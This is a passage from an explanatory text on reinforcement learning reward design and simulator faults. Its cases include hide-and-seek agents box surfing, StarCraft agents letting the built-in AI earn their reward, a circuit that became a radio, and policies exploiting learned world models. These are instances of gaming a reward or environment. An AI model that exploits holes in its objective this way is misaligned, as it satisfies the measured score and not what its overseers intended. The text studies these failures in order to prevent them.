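| 0.01 | 19.9 | 23 | 0 | Press hard |
| 0.1 | 19 | 5 | 0 | Press gently |
| 3 | −10 | −575 | 0 | Do nothing |

Any weight between about 0.026 and 2 produces gentle scratching here. The designer can find this range only by working out which behavior scores best under each weight, and the range moves if the task changes. If hard pressing completed 60 scratches instead of 25, the weight would have to exceed 0.21, so the earlier choice of 0.1 would fail.

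A penalty is also the wrong way to prevent a harm that no number of scratches could justify. The designer can instead set a force limit in the robot's controller that no action can exceed. Designers also commonly end the episode when the force passes the limit, but this works only if ending the episode yields a lower return than continuing.

### Ending rules as hidden rewards

When an episode ends, the policy receives none of the rewards that would have followed. Ending therefore acts as a penalty when those rewards are mostly positive, but when they are mostly negative, a policy can learn to end the episode early to avoid them.

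A penalty for each step, meant to encourage speed, can make crashing a robot's best policy. Suppose the robot is 50 steps from its goal and receives −1 per step and +30 on arrival, again without discounting. Reaching the goal gives a return of −20. If the robot can drive into a wall after 5 steps, and a crash ends the episode with no further penalty, crashing gives −5. Adding a crash penalty above 15 or raising the arrival reward above 45 would fix this.

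Adding a constant c to every reward can therefore change which policy scores best when policies can influence episode length. It adds c × T to the return of an episode of T steps, which favours long episodes if c is positive and short ones if c is negative. If all episodes have the same length, every return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Walking tasks often include such a constant, a *survival bonus* for each time step on which the robot has not fallen. Suppose an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the bonus is 1 per step, and walking adds 0.5 per step. A robot that stands still earns 1,000. One that walks but falls after 400 steps earns 600, and one that walks without falling earns 1,500. Walking well is the best policy, but training that proceeds by small improvements may never find it, because early, clumsy walking earns less than standing still.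 With a bonus below about 0.33, even the robot that falls after 400 steps earns more than one that stands still.

When a time limit is part of the task, the policy needs to observe the time remaining, because the best action with 5 seconds left may differ from the best action with 500, as it did for the boat with a 200-step limit.

In other tasks, the time limit exists only so that the programmer can restart the simulator. The learning algorithm should then estimate the value of the future after the cut-off instead of recording it as 0. For example, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the true value of an endless task is 100. If episodes stop after 200 steps, the algorithm counts the cut-off as a real ending, and the policy's input doesn't include the time, the average value over the episode's steps is only about 57, because the algorithm is training for a task that could end at any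 step.

The rule for ending an episode can also define part of the task. In the standard task of making a simulated humanoid run, the episode ends when the torso drops below a minimum height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and keeps a fall, and the thrashing after it, from obscuring the value of the good steps before it. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the rule in 2024 while searching for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that no gait was possible without foot contact. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and both feet almost never touching the ground.

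The researchers were looking for unusual movement, so for them this was a discovery rather than a failed training run. But it shows that only the height rule had required the robot to stay upright. A designer who deletes that rule to simplify the code, or to let the robot practise getting up, also deletes the requirement. The fix is to state the requirement separately, in the reward or as a check on the finished policy, and to keep the height rule only for its effect on training.

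### How people write reward functions

For a long time there was little research on how designers arrive at their rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021), an early survey, examined ten publications on training cars to drive. Researchers behind eight of them described their design process in correspondence, and in all eight cases they had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, and changed the weights or terms until the policy satisfied them.

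Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. Knox and colleagues had to request the missing details for the other nine. These details can determine which policy is best. For example, halving the time step doubles the number of survival bonuses per second while the reward for arriving stays the same. Knox and colleagues conjecture that papers with incomplete descriptions tend to have worse rewards, but they did not test this.

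Designers who tune a reward by trial and error fit it to the behaviour they happen to see. Booth and colleagues studied this problem experimentally in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Practitioners found it surprisingly hard to tune as few as four weights, even in a small world with a finite number of states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) returned to a version of Hungry-Thirsty, a task on which practitioners had struggled, and gave 11 practitioners different kinds of assistance in choosing between finished reward functions.

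In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners with advanced degrees the more realistic task of tuning the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land between two flags. Each participant saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and the return of each clip under the current weights. Six of the 11 also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. If there are no ties, this score is the number of pairs the weights rank as the expert did, minus the number they rank the other way, divided by the total. Agreement on 12 of 15 pairs therefore gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

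The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the designer had seen the agreement score and in 20 per cent when the designer had not. The second group had a standard error of 20 percentage points. With a mean of 20 per cent and only five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.042), but a study this small gives only a rough idea of how much the score helps.

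The rate for unaided designers is low considering how much the study simplified the job. The researchers supplied the eight terms and assumed they were sufficient, so nobody had to notice a missing term. The work was still laborious, with participants adjusting their weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

### Reward functions written by language models

In research, language models now do much of the work of writing and revising reward functions. In the Eureka method, a model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy did best, and gives the results to the model, which writes a revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one round on a button-pressing task that produced eight rewards, all of which ran without error. The success rates of the resulting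 policies ranged from zero to 89 per cent.

The paper reports that such rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. It compared six published methods, giving each the same amount of training, and tested 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, likely because, according to the paper, most of the rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the coefficients, much as the driving researchers did by hand.

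Automation adds a second layer of optimisation. Training looks for the policy with the highest written reward, while the outer search looks for the reward function R that maximises

E[F(A(R))],

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R, and F is the score that the designers use to judge it. If F has a hole, the search will favour rewards that lead policies into it. Some methods use a benchmark's own score as F, and others ask a model that can interpret images to judge pictures of the behaviour.

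Two of the researchers rated clips of the policies to see whether higher scores meant better behaviour. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score (0.78). The correlation was 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where success depends on things that are hard to judge by eye, such as contact force or the speed of an awkward gait. A low correlation may therefore reflect a bad score, a rater who could not see what mattered, or both. The raters agreed less about whether a movement looked natural (0.54) than about whether the task was complete (0.83).

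The paper predicts that stronger search methods will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless designers make naturalness part of the objective or the feedback. It did not test this prediction, though its scratching policy shows what such a gap can look like. People still had to check the clips even though a model judged them. The model scored some clips filmed from angles that hid the relevant outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they inspected the clips themselves and rendered them again.

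## Mistakes in hand-written simulators

A sound reward function can still favour the wrong behaviour if the simulated world allows something that the real one doesn't. Most simulated robots move inside a *physics engine*, a program that computes how bodies accelerate, collide and come to rest. Programmers write its rules by hand, whereas a neural simulator learns them from data. An engine has to simulate millions of attempts quickly, so its programmers replace exact physics with approximations. Each approximation works under certain conditions, and designers who build tasks on the engine rely on those conditions, often without knowing about them.

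### How an engine computes motion and contact

An engine stores the position x and velocity v of every body and updates them in short time steps. In each step it adds up the forces from gravity and motors, looks for bodies that touch, works out the contact forces that should keep them apart, and then moves everything. For a step of length h and an acceleration a, a common update is

v ← v + ha, followed by x ← x + hv.

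*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines robot benchmarks that simulate physics in steps of 2 or 4 milliseconds, with tens of steps per policy action. An object moving at 22 metres per second travels 88 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next without the engine detecting contact. Many engines offer an extra check for fast objects, but programmers often leave it off to save time.

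The update rule can also create energy from nothing, which a policy rewarded for bouncing high could exploit. Suppose a weight bobs on a frictionless spring at 10 radians per second. Its energy should stay constant, and with the update above it nearly does. But if the position update uses the old velocity instead of the new one, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (10h)², where h is the time step in seconds. With a step of 4 milliseconds, the energy grows by 49 per cent every second. With a step of 1 millisecond, it still grows by about 11 per cent.

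People who train policies may never see the simulator's step length or update rule, although both are part of the environment definition. Tedrake (2020) explains in *Robotic Manipulation* that the standard interface between simulators and learning algorithms exposes as little as possible, mainly a function that resets the world and another that advances it by one step.

Contact is harder to compute than free motion. A physics engine can quickly find the distance between two convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, so designers usually break each object into convex pieces. In RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, a drinks can consists of 22 pieces and a basket of 54. The pieces only approximate the surface that a camera would show. If a designer used a single convex piece for a mug, its hollow would be solid and nothing would fit inside.

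Because a simulator advances in discrete time steps, rigid bodies often end up overlapping, and the engine has to separate them. MuJoCo, which many researchers use, treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap over several steps. NVIDIA's PhysX pushes the bodies apart within one step, up to a user-set maximum speed. To compare the two engines, Zhou and colleagues placed RoboTwin's can in its basket in 300 poses, nearly all with a real overlap, and let go. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and ended up at least 4 centimetres away.

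| Engine and setting | Poses in which the can was thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, separation at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 | 10.6 |

Slow removal is gentler, but it leaves objects sunk into each other for longer, so a low limit is not simply the correct setting.

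Computers also store each number in a fixed amount of memory, and a value too large to fit can wrap round to a small one. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes an evolutionary algorithm that Robert Feldt used in 1997 to design a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier. It found forces so large that the calculation overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of 0, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing. The score relied on the unstated assumption that forces would stay within the range the program could represent.

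The last approximation is in the *actuator model*, the rule that turns an action into a force. In the simplest version, the joint immediately receives exactly the torque the policy outputs. Real motors respond with a delay, lose torque at high speed and work against friction in their gears. A policy that switches between full forward and full reverse torque at every time step may therefore make a robot walk well in simulation but only shake it in reality.

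### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers among movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place. At each step the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. This reward fits the game of hide-and-seek well. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 per cent, the seekers could not move and neither side scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

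Dharna and colleagues recount that in the earliest builds of a hide-and-seek game, the floor had no edge. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The designers had assumed that the game would stay in one place, but nothing in the code kept it there. To fix this, the designers put walls round the play area and added a penalty of 10 for any agent that strayed outside an 18-metre square.

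The new walls relied on another assumption, that solid objects cannot pass through them. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The likely cause is MuJoCo's soft contact, which allows objects to overlap for a few steps. A hard push can therefore drive a ramp so far into a wall that the shortest way out is on the far side.

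Another exploit took far longer to appear. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But at about 380 million episodes, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The researchers call this *box surfing*.

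A person standing on a box cannot move it by pulling on it, because their feet push back on the box just as hard. In the game, an agent moves by choosing a force that the engine applies directly to its body, whether or not the agent is on the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The designers had relied on agents needing something to push against, but the actuator model did not include that condition.

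It is debatable whether box surfing is a hole. Baker and colleagues wanted to see how competition leads to tool use, and they count surfing among six stages of strategy. But surfing would be useless to someone who hoped to transfer the seekers' skills to a robot. A designer who had watched the first 300 million episodes would have seen nothing wrong with the actuator model, so a long period without exploits is weak evidence that further training won't produce one.

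The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter, which only partly closed the hole. Their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. In its post about the project, OpenAI remarked that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways, though this was the impression of people who had built an environment and was not based on a count.

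### The StarCraft agents that handed over control

A simulator also contains code unrelated to physics, such as the code that connects learned policies to a game. In the StarCraft benchmark where agents had farmed regenerating shields, some experiments used no shaping rewards. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the reward rose during training and that the researchers believed their agents were learning to win small battles. When they watched the battles, they saw the units run out of the area where the policies could control them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and played well enough to earn the reward.

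The researchers had assumed that the learned policies would control the units throughout each battle. They fixed the problem by changing the boundary code so that the built-in AI could no longer take control of the units. A penalty for leaving the area might also have worked. The reward curve could not have revealed the problem, because the team was in fact beating its opponents, but with the built-in AI's tactics.

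### SimuGuard and the false contacts in PhysX

The agents in hide-and-seek and StarCraft gained from faults in their simulators, but a fault can also make a policy fail when it should have succeeded. In one RoboTwin episode, a robot-control model called LingBot-VA put a can into a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket and the benchmark recorded a failure. A video shows the can leaving the basket but not what launched it, because that happened between two frames.

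In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published SimuGuard, a tool for finding such events and testing what caused them. It records the motor commands, the contacts and the state of every body at each physics step. An object becomes a candidate if it has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has just changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds, and either fly free or keep striking its container violently.

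SimuGuard next discards motion that has an ordinary explanation. An object that falls a height Δz reaches a speed of √(2gΔz), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the tool keeps an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times that. After a 20-centimetre drop, for example, any peak speed up to about 3 metres per second counts as a fall. The tool also ignores objects that the robot moves indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot's base pushes across the floor. The remaining events are *contact artifacts*, motions that begin at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity explains.

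To test a cause, the researchers needed to rerun an episode exactly. SimuGuard does this by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and repeating the recorded motor commands from the first step, which matches the recording bit for bit. Loading a saved state from just before the artifact doesn't work because PhysX cannot restore its cache of contacts, so the copy drifts from the original by millimetres to centimetres. With exact replay, the researchers could leave an episode untouched until 0.1 seconds before its first artifact and then change one setting, so any later difference comes from that change. The table covers the 21 failed episodes with an artifact in the task of placing a can in a basket. The speeds are medians over those episodes and 16 successful ones that also had an artifact.

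| Setting changed | Failures that became successes | Peak speed of the can (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact search distance cut from 10 mm to 1 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 |
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 |

Adding solver iterations is a common remedy for poor physics because it lets the engine satisfy its contact constraints more precisely. Here it helped least, which makes sense if the constraint itself was wrong. When the researchers applied the speed limit from the first step, it also fixed the only two failures without an artifact, so that version could not isolate the artifact's effect.

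The recordings contained an oddity. One step before an artifact, the can and the basket wall were clearly apart, and one step later PhysX reported a deep overlap, although the can had moved less than a millimetre. Zhou and colleagues traced this to a single constant. PhysX finds the distance between convex pieces with an algorithm called GJK, which closes in on the nearest points through a series of simple figures, including triangles. A triangle whose corners lie almost on a line can upset the arithmetic, so the code in version 5.3.1 discards any triangle with

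|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷,

where ab and ac are two of its sides in metres. The quantity on the left is the square of twice the triangle's area, so a small triangle fails the test even if its shape is perfectly good. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres gives 0.018⁴, or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, and the code throws it away. The rule thus relies on triangles being larger than a couple of centimetres, and the small pieces of a thin basket wall break that condition.

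After GJK discards a good triangle, it stops early and returns points that are not the nearest ones. Later code picks a face on the wrong side of a piece and calculates a false overlap equal to the gap between the pieces plus the thickness of one of them. Across 99 artifacts in the can task, the median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. To remove that overlap in one 4-millisecond step, the pieces must separate at 5.4 metres per second.

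PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, so the same kind of triangle fails only if its sides are shorter than about 0.35 millimetres. RoboTwin's simulator still contained the older version. When the researchers ran the contact code on its own with recorded positions, the old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. The new one produced none of them and left four real contacts unchanged.

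The fault mattered most in five RoboTwin tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes of these tasks, and 40 of the 44 failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures did. But an artifact in a failed episode did not necessarily cause the failure. Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failures with artifacts, applying the speed limit only to the thrown object and only for 0.3 seconds, and 21 became successes. They did the same with 19 successful episodes that contained an artifact, and 10 became failures. The fault had therefore apparently produced some successes too, since a can that is thrown out of the basket sometimes lands back in it. When both sets of replays are counted, the success rate on the five tasks rises from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent. If every episode with an artifact could have gone either way, the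 true rate could lie between 75.8 and 98.5 per cent.

A more direct test is to change only the threshold and let the policy choose its actions anew. In this repaired engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 of 100 in the released engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The rise in successes is modest evidence by itself, because the policy acts partly at random. Of the 83 starting scenes that both runs scored, 8 led to success only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the released one. In a larger run, another model, HyVLA, also succeeded more often in the repaired engine, in 196 of 200 episodes compared with 179. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results barely changed (719 successes in 780 episodes, compared with 721 in the released engine), as expected if the threshold matters mainly for thin walls.

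The same fault also affected RoboTwin's own scripted demonstration, which is given the exact position of every object. In the can task, the demonstration failed on 22 starting scenes, and 16 of those attempts contained an artifact. RoboTwin scores policies only on scenes where the demonstration succeeds, so the fault also influenced which scenes counted.

The effects were smaller elsewhere, and the detector was less reliable. Engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flags in the can task, but on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26 and 30 per cent of the manually checked flags were real. In LIBERO, which runs on MuJoCo, 650 of 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or table, by up to 37.7 millimetres. MuJoCo pushes the objects out before the policy acts, and the score barely changes.

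Zhou and colleagues audited how finished policies were scored, and they give no example of a policy that learned to exploit the false contact. If someone trained a policy by reinforcement learning in the released engine, the most direct effect would be that some correct placements received the reward for a failure, and training would make those placements less likely.

### The reality gap in measured results

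The RoboDojo benchmark has seven tasks with both simulated and real-robot versions. Zhou and colleagues ran eight models on the simulated versions and compared the results with RoboDojo's published real-robot results.

| Model | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the robot (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0 | 39.7 | 31.7 | −8.0 |
| OpenWAM | 19.4 | 24.4 | +5.0 |
| π0.5 | 17.1 | 12.8 | −4.3 |
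| X-VLA | 15.8 | 3.3 | −12.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 5.2 | 3.9 | −1.3 |
| π0 | 3.6 | 1.7 | −1.9 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.1 | 7.2 | +5.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | +0.4 |

The models' average success rate is 13.0 per cent in simulation and 10.8 per cent on the robot, but the reality gap for individual models is much larger and can go in either direction. X-VLA succeeds almost five times as often in simulation, while InternVLA-A1 succeeds more than three times as often on the robot. The models still rank in roughly the same order in both settings, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

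Contact artifacts do not explain these differences, because correcting for them leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. Friction, motor response and camera images are obvious possible causes, but this comparison cannot separate their effects. The simulated runs also used weights released for simulation, so the differences may come partly from how each model was trained.

The same researchers got a better result for RoboTwin. HyVLA came first of five models in the released engine but fourth on a real robot, and after the repair the rank correlation between simulator and robot rose from 0.40 to 0.97. This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the robot tasks differed from the simulated ones and each model had only 30 attempts. The best four succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of them, which is too close to establish an order.

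Some engineers argue that careful modelling widens the reality gap, since each detail adds an assumption that may be false. Tedrake disagrees, because a careful model can also include how uncertain its details are. A designer who doesn't know the friction of a table can specify a range of values and randomise over it during training. Separate credibility standards cover how much evidence a simulator needs before anyone relies on it.

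### A circuit that became a radio

Training on a real machine avoids a simulator's errors, but the machine's surroundings become part of the environment. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm in 2002 to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The algorithm worked on a physical board of programmable switches with plug-in components such as transistors. The researchers left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm, to see whether evolution would find another way to set it.

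The researchers' score rewarded a circuit for producing any signal, even noise, for matching a target of 25,000 cycles per second, and for holding a steady frequency. The credit for any signal was meant to give the search a starting point, much like a shaping reward. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The researchers found that it was a radio receiver rather than an oscillator. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the circuit amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

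Bird and Layzell assumed that any signal at the output would originate in the circuit, but they did not shield the board or check where the signal came from. They also measured each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the stray signals were steady enough over that time to score well. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the fluctuating frequency, and switching off the nearby computers would have revealed the source. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution on unconstrained hardware may exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior".

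## Mistakes in simulators learned from data

A *learned simulator*, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to simulate an environment. Its mistakes depend on what the recordings contain, how the network learned from them, and which situations the policy reaches during training, so a programmer cannot fix them by looking up and correcting a faulty constant.

### How a network becomes a training environment

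Developers first record the system they want to imitate, saving the state, the action and the next state at every time step. They then train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. To use the network as a simulator, they give it a starting state and let a policy choose an action. The network predicts the next state, the policy chooses an action for that state, and the cycle repeats, producing a *rollout*. The reward function scores the predicted states, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its return. If real episodes can end early, for example because a robot falls, a network has to predict that too.

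The Robotic World Model (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) works this way for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The state consists of 45 numbers, including the velocity of the body and the angle, speed and torque of 12 joints. The network reads the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, 50 times per simulated second. Another network predicts foot contacts and the end of the episode. Each policy update uses 4,096 imagined robots, each simulated for 100 steps, or 2 seconds of motion.

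### Small errors that grow

Because the network reads its own predictions, an error at one step affects all later steps. In a simple model, each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor g. After T steps the total is

ε(1 + g + g² + … + gᵀ⁻¹).

| Factor g | Error after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ε | 8.0ε | 19.9ε |
| 1 | ε | 10ε | 100ε |
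| 1.05 | ε | 12.6ε | 2,610ε |

A test of one-step predictions can't tell these three simulators apart, although the last one is useless after 100 steps.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), an audit of the Robotic World Model completed in November 2026, measures how much this matters. Singh is an independent researcher who did most of the work on a 2017 laptop, with AI assistance, and no other group has reproduced the results. The audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground, and it uses only simulated data, with no hardware tests. Singh rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

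Some of the rebuilt networks learned by *teacher forcing*, predicting each step from the true previous state. Others learned from their own 8-step rollouts, as in the published method, which exposed them to their own errors during training. Teacher forcing gave 10 per cent less error than rollout training one step ahead, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368. Singh held out each of ten recorded episodes in turn, and the networks trained on rollouts had less error at 368 steps on all ten.

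The training method also affected whether small errors grew or shrank. In networks trained one step ahead, a small error grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, which multiplies it by about 3.4 over 2 seconds. In networks trained on 8-step rollouts, it shrank at a rate of 0.43 per second, to about 0.4 of its size over the same time. But a network can be accurate without shrinking errors. The trained network that Li and colleagues released amplifies small errors and still predicts well, perhaps because it learned from about 750 times as much data.

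### Why a policy leaves the data

Errors also depend on which states the policy visits. The network has training examples only near the recorded states, and elsewhere its predictions can be almost anything. As in any simulator, training favours errors that raise the score, so the policy learns to visit states where the network's predictions are too optimistic, and no real outcome corrects those predictions.

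*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case, using a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The policy earns 1 point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average of 750. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player died. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the second network's simulation of the game.

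In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the learned simulator's monsters from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that made it vanish. Nothing like this works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the policy could also read the second network's internal memory, which is like letting a player see inside the game engine.

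Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. The second network predicts a probability for each possible next picture, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how often the simulator picks less likely ones. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so a trick that needs an exact response from the simulator becomes unreliable. The table gives average survival times over 100 episodes of the real game.

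| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that acts at random scores 210 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful. Low temperatures had removed the danger from the simulated game. At 0.10, the simulator almost always produced the most likely continuation, in which no monster fires, whatever the policy did, so the policy didn't have to exploit anything to score well.

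Randomness is an imprecise remedy because it disturbs correct predictions as well as wrong ones. The designers also need scores from the real game to choose the best temperature, because simulated scores fall as the temperature rises.

### A recording with no falls

Singh's audit found a similar gap in a robot's training data. Li and colleagues released a file of 10,000 recorded rows, equal to 200 seconds of trotting, that contains no falls, so a network trained on it has no examples of falling to learn from. The code makes this worse by training the fall-prediction network only on recorded states, although the network is later used on imagined ones.

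Singh built a model of the robot in the MuJoCo physics engine to test policies outside the learned simulators. Li and colleagues' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, which suggests that the model is a fair test of walking. Singh then trained policies in three rebuilt simulators learned from the released recording.

Inside these simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model. Their imagined returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the released network fell far less often, but its imagined return was only 2.07. A designer who chose by imagined return would therefore have picked a policy that fell in every episode in the physics model.

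The policies had also moved away from the data, with imagined states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded ones as those of Li and colleagues' policy. Even when given the real history just before a fall, the simulators predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases. The unstated assumption was that 200 seconds of successful walking would teach a network everything needed for training, including what happens when walking fails.

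### Better predictions and worse policies

More accurate predictions did not reliably give better policies. Singh made 18 adapted copies of the released network, which does produce walking policies, by training it further on data from the physics model. Singh then trained two or three policies in each copy and scored them on how well they followed the commanded speed and direction without falling. On this walking score, Li and colleagues' policy got 0.942, standing still got 0.069, and two policies trained in the unmodified network got 0.610 and 0.573. A copy counted as failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

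| Learning rate | Extra training steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the released network did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them failed. Those 13 included the three copies with the lowest one-step error and the three with the lowest eight-step error. Only two copies were more accurate than the released network at 100 steps.

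Singh measured these errors on recordings of a good policy walking, but a new policy starts out clumsy and visits many other states. That may explain part of the result, though Singh does not claim to know the cause. The main statistical tests, which Singh had fixed in advance, were inconclusive about whether any measure of error predicts which simulators produce policies that can walk. The policies were also trained for only 500 updates each, and even the two from the unmodified network fell in about a third of their episodes.

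Running Li and colleagues' policy inside each simulator to see whether it still walked worked best of the quick checks. How well the policy followed its commands in each simulator had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the walking scores of newly trained policies. But all 19 simulators in this comparison were derived from one network, so the check may only measure how much each copy differs from the original. It also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

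### Subtracting disagreement from the reward

One remedy is to pay the policy less where the simulator is unsure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u measures the simulator's uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A common choice for u is *ensemble disagreement*. The designer trains several networks on the same recordings and measures how far their predictions differ. Networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ where they had to guess.

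Suppose a familiar step has a reward of 1 and a disagreement of 0.1, while an unfamiliar step has a predicted reward of 3 and a disagreement of 2.5. At λ = 1, the familiar step is worth 0.9 and the unfamiliar one 0.5, so the policy stays near the data. At λ = 0.5, they are worth 0.95 and 1.75, so the policy moves away from the data.

The penalised reward comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). If u is at least as large as the harm that the simulator's errors can do, a policy's penalised return is never higher than its real return. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that in practice nobody knows the true error. Designers therefore use rules of thumb for u, such as the largest disagreement among the networks. Yu and colleagues used the largest variance that any network predicted for its own output.

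Li, Krause and Hutter added a disagreement penalty, weighted by λ, to their robot simulator in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). When λ was 0.5 or less, policies earned high imagined rewards by exploiting the simulator's errors. When λ was 1, imagined reward rose steadily, disagreement stayed under control, and the policy also performed well outside the learned simulator.

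Singh tested the released version of this penalty and found that it ranks errors well but greatly understates their size. At 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error. To cover 68 per cent of outcomes, as one standard deviation should, the disagreement would need to be 6.6 times as large one step ahead and 31 times as large at 100 steps. A larger λ could correct a constant shortfall, but not one that grows during a rollout. Each of the five predictors shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which is one reason for the shortfall. Training five separate networks halved the shortfall at 100 steps.

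Using each predictor's own variance instead, as Yu and colleagues did, would not help in this code. The code draws a random prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ and trains on its squared distance from the true value y. On average this equals

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest when σ = 0, however noisy the robot is. Training therefore teaches each predictor to report almost no uncertainty.

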